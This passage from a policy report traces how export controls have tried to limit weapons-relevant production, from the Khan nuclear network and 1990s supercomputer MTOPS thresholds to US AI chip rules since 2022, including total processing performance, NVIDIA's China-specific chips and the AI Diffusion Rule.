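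Foreign availability is the main argument for these changes. A US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* said that the United States should not cede the drone market to Turkey and China. The Congressional Research Service noted that Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could legitimise a later one for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. The January 2025 policy also covers some missiles, which partly supports his warning.

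### The Khan network

The worst failure of production control in the nuclear field began inside Urenco's supply chain. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment project from 1972 to 1975. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts. Nobody applied for an export licence, so the licensing system could not have stopped the transfer.

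Export licensing might have stopped Pakistan's purchases, but the control lists covered little enrichment equipment. According to a working paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, the committee that interprets the NPT's export clause added only "a few specific items" of enrichment equipment in December 1978, then added more detail on centrifuges in February 1984. By then Pakistan had bought much of what it needed from European companies and was enriching uranium. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

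Khan and his associates also sold what they had learned:

- Iran began buying centrifuge designs and parts in 1987, and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium.
- Libya began buying in 1997. It gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, and had not enriched any uranium.
- North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s or soon after, and showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in 2010.

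One leak had created a supplier outside the NSG, and the group's consent rules did not bind it. But the results also support the Bucy panel's view that a transfer needs a capable receiver. Libya had money and shiploads of parts, but little of the industry and few of the engineers it needed. Iran had more industry and more engineers and still took 19 years, though its own choices and mistakes in its programme caused some of the delay.

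Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. That year the NSG adopted a "catch-all" rule that lets governments control unlisted items that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The UN Security Council also required all states, not only members of supplier groups, to have export controls.

### States that built production under denial

Iraq got around the lists by buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items that were covered. The IAEA document describes this without naming Iraq. NSG members responded in 1992 with a second list for dual-use goods, including tools for making enrichment plant parts.

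North Korea exposed another weakness, which is that safeguards last only as long as a government tolerates them. It removed the IAEA's equipment from its reactor and reprocessing plant, then announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003) warned that North Korea could separate weapons-grade plutonium within perhaps a few months. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. It had also built a missile industry outside the MTCR, starting from Soviet-designed missiles it is thought to have obtained from Egypt, and it sold missiles and production help to Iran and Pakistan.

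The missile rules have had successes too. In the early 1990s, Argentina cancelled the Condor II, a missile it was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Supplier restrictions had made the work harder, though American pressure and Argentina's lack of money probably mattered at least as much.

India's space programme is the closest thing to a clean test of what happens when a supplier sells a product but withholds the technology to make it. In 1991 a Russian agency agreed to sell India upper-stage rocket engines and the technology to produce them. The United States objected under its missile export laws and imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines but withhold the technology. India flew its satellite launcher with Russian engines from 2001 while its engineers developed their own, which first succeeded in flight in January 2014. The refusal may have delayed India's engine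 by a decade or more. It did little to limit India's military missiles, which use other kinds of engine. India joined the MTCR in 2016.

South Korea turned to Russia as well. Wilson and Swope blame the American policy, in place for years, of refusing to support new space-launch programmes even in friendly countries. A rocket with a Russian first stage put a South Korean satellite into orbit in 2013, and in 2022 South Korea reached orbit with a rocket it had developed itself.

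## Supercomputer controls in the 1990s

US officials worried about exports of finished supercomputers because a weapons laboratory with a fast enough computer can simulate nuclear explosions, even if nobody in the country could have built the computer. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, were mostly willing to sell reactors and worried about the plants that make the fuel.

Early supercomputers were fairly easy to control. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) notes that they were large, that manufacturers built few of them, and that buyers needed long-term support from the vendor. This made it hard to buy and run one in secret. Japan learned to build supercomputers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their controls. By the end of the 1980s, manufacturers were finding cheaper ways to reach similar speeds,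 chiefly by running many ordinary microprocessors in parallel.

### MTOPS and the early thresholds

Officials used a measure called composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers. The formula took each processor's maximum speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and added the results, usually giving less weight to processors after the first. This produced a theoretical speed for the whole machine. A machine's speed on a real problem also depends on its software, its memory and the connections between its processors.

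In early 1993 the US government defined a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. That autumn the Clinton administration, which computer makers had lobbied hard, raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, Johnston reported. The level at which exporters needed a licence rose more gradually, to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994 and 2,000 in January 1996. A PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), so an office computer in 1998 was about twice as fast as the early 1993 threshold for a supercomputer.

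Russia, China and India could build computers near the 2,000 MTOPS line, but only a few, and of lower quality than Western ones. A companion report that GAO published on the same day collected what officials knew:

- China had built two series, Galaxy and Dawning, with American technology. Officials believed that they started at about 2,500 MTOPS, and could not confirm China's announcement of a 13,000 MTOPS Galaxy.
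- India's Param computers ran on American microprocessors, at an estimated 2,000 MTOPS. India did not let US officials test them.
- Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, according to one Energy Department official.

China and India were therefore between using and producing. They could assemble a fairly fast computer as long as they could get American processors. Russia's chip industry was too weak to supply good processors. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) reported in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper, that the industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, when American chips had over a million.

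The same paper considered whether controlling parts could stop such countries from assembling machines. It argued that this would probably not work for standard microprocessors, because manufacturers made them in batches of 100,000 or more and a smuggler could fit hundreds in a suitcase. Custom parts and system software were better candidates for control. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software for its parallel computers, and the hardware was nearly useless without it.

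### The four tiers of January 1996

In January 1996 the administration sorted the world into four tiers and gave each its own thresholds, which GAO set out as follows:

| Tier | Countries | When exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 countries, including most of Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never, though they had to keep records |
| 2 | 106 countries, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
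| 3 | 50 countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel | From 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers and uses; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer, with refusal likely |

Officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programmes of concern, membership of nonproliferation regimes, the quality of the country's export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and past licensing decisions. None of the criteria covered what computers a country could build or what it would do with faster ones.

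The tier 3 rule for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS was unusual because the need for a licence depended on the buyer. A Chinese university could buy a 5,000 MTOPS computer without a licence, but a Chinese weapons institute could not. The exporter had to tell them apart. Some officials and companies told GAO that the industry lacked the information to do this, particularly for buyers in China, about whom the government often had information that the seller lacked.

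Congress partly reversed the arrangement in late 1997, after news that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese weapons facilities. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. The President also had to report to Congress on foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect on US security before raising a threshold, as GAO described in its review of a later change.

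### The Stanford framework

The administration drew much of its justification for the 1996 rules from a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned at Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that a speed threshold makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great national security importance need high-performance computers, and people cannot solve them, or can solve them only badly, without such machines.
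2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue these problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The control needs the first two premises to justify it and the third to make it workable. The third premise sets a floor for the threshold, the speed below which governments can't realistically stop machines from spreading. The first two set a ceiling, the speed at which the next important military applications begin. A defensible threshold lies between the two. If the floor rises above the speeds needed for every application worth protecting, no defensible threshold exists and the control no longer serves its purpose.

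To find the floor, the study considered six features of a computer: its power, how easily its owner can upgrade it, its size, how many units the maker sells, whether the maker sells directly or through resellers, and what the cheapest version costs. Nearly all of these features made an early supercomputer controllable, since it was a large, expensive machine that the maker sold directly to a few customers and then helped to run. A mid-1990s server built from microprocessors was small, and resellers handled many of the sales. The buyer could start with a cheap version and add processors later without telling anybody.

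The study assumed that a new model took at most two years to reach a mature market. After that, owners began replacing their machines, and the makers lost track of the old ones on the second-hand market. The floor each year was therefore roughly the speed of the fastest small, widely sold machines of two years before, and it rose as fast as those machines improved.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, doubling about every two and a half years. For the ceiling, they found one group of military research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and one group of applications for military operations starting at about 10,000, including detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

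By these figures, the floor would pass the first group by about 1997 and the second before 2000. New applications could still appear at higher speeds, and the authors wanted the government to look for them in yearly reviews. But they suspected that most military uses of such computers were already possible on machines that nobody could control, or would be by the end of the decade.

In 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce and the Pentagon released a successor study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998). It concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Military applications were plentiful, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that a feasible control would severely set back. The study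 provided much of the basis for a further loosening of the controls in 1999.

### GAO's critique and the Stanford authors' reply

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the 1996 decision at the request of Senator Thad Cochran. Its September 1998 report found little evidence behind the existing threshold and did not propose a better one.

The first complaint was that the Stanford study had no data to show that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study defined uncontrollability as a relation between how hard it is to track machines and how much government and industry are willing to pay to do so, but never estimated the cost. Its thresholds for the six features were also vague; for example, tracking might become difficult at 200 units or at several thousand. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' 1999 hearing *GAO Report on High Performance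 Computers*, Cochran asked whether a computer could count as uncontrollable under the study's definition simply because nobody wanted to pay to control it. GAO's witness agreed that one could read the definition that way.

GAO also objected that nobody had assessed the threat. The study's terms of reference required an assessment of what countries of concern could do with these computers, but the study covered only American uses. GAO found no analysis to support the Defense Department's claim that it had taken the risks into account. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had relevant information on nuclear weapons, but the officials revising the rules had not used it.

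Officials could not document the basis for the 2,000 MTOPS line either. It was odd to require licences for military buyers at 2,000 if machines below 4,000 were already beyond control. Commerce officials said they had wanted to be conservative and no minutes of the meetings existed. The line may still have had some use, because a licence requirement forbids a manufacturer to sell directly to a military laboratory without a licence, even where a government can't stop resale.

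The new rules greatly reduced licensing. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more. Of these, 77 went to China and 19 to India, all 96 without individual licences.

The Stanford authors did not accept the first complaint. GAO testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that they considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach, but were less sure how precise their definition of "uncontrollable" was. They had no figures for how many machines of each speed were in use. On the threat assessment, Goodman answered that the US government did not systematically collect data on how other countries used such computers. Both Stanford studies recommended gathering better data.

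The second answer is stronger, since outside academics could hardly produce intelligence that the government had not gathered. On controllability, GAO had the stronger argument. It pointed out that the 1998 study itself proposed licensing each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, instead of its speed on the day of export. This would remove the worry about secret upgrades, and GAO said it would make the machines controllable again. Controllability evidently depends partly on the rules, not only on a machine's size and price.

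In June 1998 the Energy Department finished a study of how nuclear weapons programmes could use high-performance computers. According to GAO, the study found that faster computers would help China's programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because it had already run so many tests. A country building its first, simple bombs could manage with personal computers. India and Pakistan had new data from their recent weapons tests, so they might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

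That range lies entirely below the Stanford floor, so countries would pursue important applications at speeds that the study considered impossible to control. GAO treated the missing threat assessment as the most serious flaw in the 1996 decision, but a good assessment might have shown only that the danger was real and that licences could do little about it. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, made a similar argument at the hearing. He said that selling PCs also harmed national security, because people could design nuclear weapons on them, and that the government could not do much about it.

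### No foreign makers, and still hard to control

GAO looked for foreign companies that could replace American suppliers and found few. Of Japan's three major makers, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not provide usable figures. One German company had made several sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. A British company said it had never sold one outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones, and American exporters reported losing no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

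Reinsch did not really dispute that American companies dominated the market. He called foreign availability of secondary importance because he was worried about American machines that were already abroad. By his department's count, companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, and a few thousand more between 5,000 and 10,000. Some second-hand machines were for sale on the Internet. Many of the countries that bought the computers had no reexport controls, and German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce American reexport controls on unlicensed machines.

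GAO and Reinsch could both be right, because they were answering different questions. GAO asked whether a Chinese buyer could turn to another manufacturer, and the answer was mostly no. Reinsch asked whether the buyer could get an American computer anyway. The legal test of foreign availability counts only non-US sources, so it would exclude a used American server on sale in Frankfurt.

The difference matters most when a buyer needs only a few units. If one in 200 of the computers exported in those 21 months had been diverted, about 20 machines would have reached buyers the rules were meant to exclude. That many machines could help a weapons laboratory a good deal, though they would do little for a national economy. When there are no foreign makers, the supplier's government can refuse a sale, but to deny use it must also track every unit it lets its companies sell to anyone else. For a small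 machine sold by the thousand, this may be a greater burden than the government or its allies will accept.

GAO could not establish whether improper reexports from tier 1 countries had occurred, and the Commerce Department had no evidence on their scale. Restricting sales to these allies too could have reduced the risk, but they bought 72 per cent of the machines. Reinsch also warned that shutting American companies out of markets would bring Korean, Taiwanese and European competitors into the high end within 9 to 12 months. His department had an interest in making that argument, and nobody tested the prediction.

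### Site visits and the Russian laboratory

After the 1996 revision, 17 American computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. This is the best-documented failure of the controls, and it did not involve resale. The sale was illegal because of who the buyer was. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating US export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, but the fine did not reverse the delivery.

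To catch diversions, the Commerce Department relied on post-shipment verifications, in which an official visited the site to confirm that the computer was there. The 1997 law required one for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. A visit could show that nobody had moved the computer, but not what it was running. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that users could easily conceal what a computer was running, and that the visiting officials had no computer training. Experts could learn more from a computer's internal records, but this would be very expensive and intrusive.

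Some export licences carried stronger conditions, such as inspection of the computer's logs, short-notice visits or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed logs and did not conduct short-notice visits or remote monitoring, and they regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's job. The Bucy panel had objected to much the same arrangement in 1976.

Visits also needed the host government's consent. China refused them until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed. *Concerns Over High Performance*, a chapter of a House committee's report on technology transfers to China, later reported that US officials had made only one end-use check on a high-performance computer there.

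The exporters' records could not supply the missing information. Companies had to report each machine's end user, but some named their resellers instead, and one listed the end use of several computers as "resale".

### Clustering and the end of MTOPS

A buyer could also get past the thresholds by buying a computer below the limit and adding processors. Reinsch said that some systems rated under 1,000 or 2,000 MTOPS could reach 5,000 or 6,000 this way. A Defense Department study that the House committee cited found a similar loophole in the 1997 law. A buyer could notify officials of a machine just under 7,000 MTOPS and then upgrade it with parts that were each too slow to require notification. Several agencies told GAO that they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines.

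The other way was clustering, linking separate computers to work on one problem together. Five of the 408 MTOPS office PCs had a combined rating that reached the 2,000 line, and 18 exceeded 7,000. A cluster runs slower than its combined rating suggests, because the computers have to wait for data from each other and the slowest link holds up the rest. This greatly slows work on problems where every piece depends on its neighbours, but has little effect on those that divide into independent pieces. The 1998 Stanford study still argued that clustering alone should not determine the thresholds.

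In 1998 GAO criticised the administration for claiming without evidence that computers could not be controlled, but it soon changed its view. In a later report, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO called the whole system ineffective because controls on individual machines could not stop countries of concern from linking many slower ones. Licence thresholds applied to each machine as it was exported, and by then a buyer could import computers that needed no licence and assemble them into a supercomputer.

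Ordinary computers later exceeded the old thresholds. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many were faster than the machines that had needed a licence for any Chinese buyer in 1996. The government had raised the limits repeatedly by then, and industry critics wanted to drop MTOPS because it no longer reflected how computers worked.

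In 2006 the United States replaced it with adjusted peak performance, a change the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed. The new measure includes only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matter most in scientific work. Each processor's peak rate is multiplied by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, the specialised kind used in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 if it is not. A machine built from ordinary chips therefore gets a third of the rating, in trillions of operations per second, of a vector machine with the same peak speed. This moved the control back towards specialised hardware, which fewer companies made and which a cluster of PCs could not easily replace, though it still did not cover computers that a buyer linked together after delivery. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised a licence exception named after the measure. By then the bureau was rating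 advanced AI chips on a separate scale, total processing performance.

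## The listing of AI chips since 2022

The 1990s computer controls set a lower threshold for military buyers in China than for civilian ones. The United States dropped that distinction when it listed AI chips in October 2022. The new entries define a chip by its performance, and the licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, whatever the intended use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It believed that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military planning and track its citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to obtain or make the chips, and it called Chinese production of them "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment, because withholding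 only the chips would have given Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own and left them able to buy the machines to do it.

### The October 2022 entries

Entry 3A090 lists the chips, and 4A090 lists computers, circuit boards and components that contain them. BIS needed the second entry because data centres mostly buy boards and complete servers instead of loose chips. BIS also controlled the related software and know-how.

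To fall under 3A090, a chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and reach a processing speed that BIS set at 4,800 on a scale explained below. The data-rate requirement reflected how developers train large AI models. They spread the work over thousands of chips, which constantly send each other results, so slow links can hold up the whole cluster.

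BIS presumed denial for most licence applications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for some chips. The control was also unilateral, though BIS promised to replace it if one of the supplier groups adopted its own version. This was never very likely, because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists.

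Chips that missed either test could still fall under a lower entry, 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second. That entry requires a licence for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but not to an ordinary buyer in China.

BIS also tried to address clustering, which had made the 1990s thresholds ineffective. A new end-use control required a licence for certain less powerful items if the exporter knew they were going into a supercomputer in China.

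### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS rewrote 3A090, explaining that some chips below the original threshold could train AI models nearly as well as those above it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The revised entry no longer tests the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and instead uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

TPP starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in an AI model:

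TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

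In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length gives similar scores for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. Exporters must use the speed for "dense" calculations, because many datasheets advertise a figure twice as high that assumes the chip can skip some of the numbers.

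Like MTOPS, TPP measures theoretical peak performance. It does not account for memory or software. The 64-bit measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 would have been useless for AI chips, because AI developers mostly use numbers with far fewer bits.

### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would have invited clustering again. BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", so it added a second measure:

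performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a chipmaker can't lower the density by attaching a cheap slab of older silicon. The October 2023 thresholds combine the two measures:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
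| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The figure of 5.92 is close to the density of a very large chip that just reaches 4,800. NVIDIA's H100, one of the largest single-die chips, has an area of about 814 square millimetres, and 4,800 divided by 814 is 5.90. The second row of the table therefore covers smaller chips that have as much computing power per square millimetre.

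An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If a company cut it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the original's density of about 6.0, so each would fall under 3A090.a. If the company cut it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside 3A090 entirely. The density test makes the workaround harder but still possible, since the buyer has to connect four chips and loses some speed in the links.

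A data-centre chip in 3A090.a needs a licence for export to China. An exporter could ship a chip in 3A090.b there without one under a new exception, Notified Advanced Computing, if it told BIS 25 days in advance and the agency did not object. The exception excludes military users and military end uses.

### The A100, A800, H100 and H20

NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of these chips, has twice changed its products to fit the rules. The table below applies both versions of 3A090 to four of its data-centre chips. Speeds are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second and link rates in gigabytes per second. The figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, except those for the H20, which are widely reported. The H100 figures are for its fastest original version.

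| Chip | Speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link rate | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Listed | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Not listed | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Listed | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not listed | Not listed |

The A100 barely met both of the 2022 tests. NVIDIA introduced the A800 within weeks of the rule. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it below the threshold of the first test and made it legal to sell in China without a licence. NVIDIA did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. The A800 became subject to the controls once BIS dropped the link test, because its TPP was already above 4,800.

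For the H20, NVIDIA slowed the processor instead. It kept the H100's fast links and large die but switched off much of the computing hardware. The chip misses the first row of 3A090.b because its TPP is 32 points, or just over 1 per cent, below the threshold of 2,400. It misses the second row because its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The unused silicon still counts towards the die area, which helps keep the density down.

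The 2023 rule forced a large cut in chip speed. Measured by TPP, the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, while the A800 kept all of the A100's. To match the H100's peak speed, a Chinese buyer would need between six and seven H20s for every H100, plus the electricity and networking to run them.

But TPP does not measure memory, where the H20 is stronger than the original H100. A chip running a finished AI model for users often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better at running models than would be expected from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that the requirement also covered other chips with the same memory or link speeds. The government later allowed sales again under licence. BIS had been able to restrict the H20 without changing the published thresholds,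 but companies that relied on them got no warning.

### Chips not sold for data centres

Many gaming chips are fast enough to meet the tests in 3A090, and BIS did not want to require licences for all of them. Note 2 to the entry exempts a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker does not design or market it for data centres.

NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence for China. NVIDIA's RTX 4080, a gaming chip, is faster, with a TPP of about 3,100, and has an even higher density. Its performance would also place it under 3A090.a, but Note 2 exempts it, so it does not need that licence.

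A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays on the list, though it qualifies for the notification exception. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calculated a TPP of about 5,285 for the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming chip at the time. NVIDIA made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D.

Note 2 lists chips by purpose, based on what the maker designed them for and how it advertises them. Officials can check this from a datasheet, so the note is much easier to apply than an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do. But the listing doesn't show where a chip ends up, and Gupta and colleagues cite reports that people in China were using RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI work.

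The technical difference between consumer and data-centre chips is also smaller than it looks. The RTX 4090's hardware allows cards to exchange data directly, but NVIDIA blocked this in software and kept the feature for its data-centre chips. In June 2024 the American start-up Tiny Corp released modified software that removed the restriction.

BIS added Note 2 so that the control would not cover more and more consumer chips as they improved. But the ceiling of 4,800 is fixed, so the note works only for a while. The fastest gaming chip had already passed the ceiling when the rule came out, and cheaper ones will presumably follow. The MTOPS thresholds had the same problem with office computers.

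### Training AI models on chips below the threshold

Gupta and colleagues argued that such thresholds are futile because better software can make up for slower hardware. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent reported in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20 chips. The model matched or beat leading open models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests.

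Tencent used well-known methods to save computing power. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and divided the model's data among many chips, because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. The training code enabled fast direct communication between chips, which the H20 still supported.

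The main evidence that Tencent used H20s is its own statement. Gupta and colleagues examined the code and ruled out AMD chips, older NVIDIA chips and ordinary gaming cards, but could not tell an H20 from an A100 or an H100. Tencent had reported using A100s for another model that May, so it had access to restricted chips too.

The paper also described the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure it took from a news report. By TPP, it is closer to one-seventh. Tencent's result is more impressive if its chips were that much slower, but it may also have needed far more of them. Gupta and colleagues did not report how many chips Tencent used or for how long, so the case shows that a company can train a good model on H20s, but not how much extra hardware or time this takes.

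Better evidence of the burden appeared a month later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links, and BIS did not list it until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for moving data. They also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform but leaves its TPP unchanged. V3 was among the best open models in the world. The link test of 2022 had evidently done little to hinder DeepSeek beyond requiring some extra engineering and the use of part of each chip for communication.

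The strong claim in *Whack-a-Chip*, that a hardware threshold can't stop a capable company from training good models, has held up well. But that doesn't show the controls are futile, because companies with better chips can use the same software methods. The methods lower the cost of training for everyone and need not close the gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Chinese companies have also gone to a lot of trouble to get the listed chips, which few would do if the H20 were just as good. Gupta and colleagues describe stockpiling, black-market purchases, buying through subsidiaries and renting chips from cloud companies.

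Whether the thresholds are a good tool therefore depends on what BIS expects them to achieve. They are a poor way to keep China from having capable AI models at all, but they may be a reasonable way to make each model more expensive and limit how many large projects Chinese companies can run at once. Those aims are closer to the "lead time" that the Bucy panel wanted to preserve.

### Chips made in Taiwan

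NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. A chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai never passes through the United States, so the ordinary definition of an export doesn't cover it. BIS claims authority over such chips through the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which it introduced in October 2022.

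The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) provides two ways to bring a foreign-made chip under US law. In both, the chip must meet the tests in 3A090 or a related entry.

- The chip is a "direct product" of listed US technology or software. An NVIDIA chip designed with listed American know-how would qualify.
- The chip comes from a factory that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or that has a major component which is. It makes no difference where the component was built.

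The second route matters most for chips designed and made outside the United States. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the finished chip falls under US law because TSMC's factories depend on American machines for several production steps. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to send the chip to China. Under BIS's 2022 rule, the Chinese company may also need a US licence to send its design out of China for manufacture, if it used certain American software to create the design.

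The AI chip controls restrict use but rely on an advantage in production. The United States can limit who uses a chip made in Taiwan because TSMC can't easily make it without American equipment, software and spare parts. If TSMC could replace all of these, BIS would lose its legal claim to chips designed without American technology and its main practical means of making TSMC comply. TSMC's American machines are keystone equipment in the Bucy panel's sense, but here they give Washington a say in whom TSMC supplies.

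It also puts BIS in a much better position than in the 1990s, when it could not count on allies to enforce American reexport controls. BIS now has to persuade only a few large chipmakers, each with a great deal to lose. But every use of the rule gives foreign companies a reason to look for equipment without American technology. The rule also does not cover chips that a Chinese factory makes from a Chinese design with purely Chinese tools and know-how, so it cannot replace separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

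### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2022 entries required licences for exports to China and, to a lesser extent, to a few other countries such as Iran. In 2023 BIS found that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. For most of the added countries BIS would presume approval of licence applications, so the main purpose was to let officials see where the chips were going.

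The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, sorted countries into three tiers, and added a control on the weights of some AI models.

The first tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could get chips anywhere in the group without an individual licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The third tier was China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, and the existing restrictions continued for all of them.

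All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. A buyer there could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a licence exception. For larger amounts, it needed a licence or approval as a trusted data-centre operator. BIS also capped each country's total at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though some chips for approved operators did not count towards the cap.

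According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The first purpose is the stronger argument for controlling sales to countries that are not adversaries, because buyers in China could otherwise get chips through any country that can import them freely, as with the supercomputers of the 1990s. A cap on chip imports also limits how much computing power a Chinese company could rent in a friendly country.

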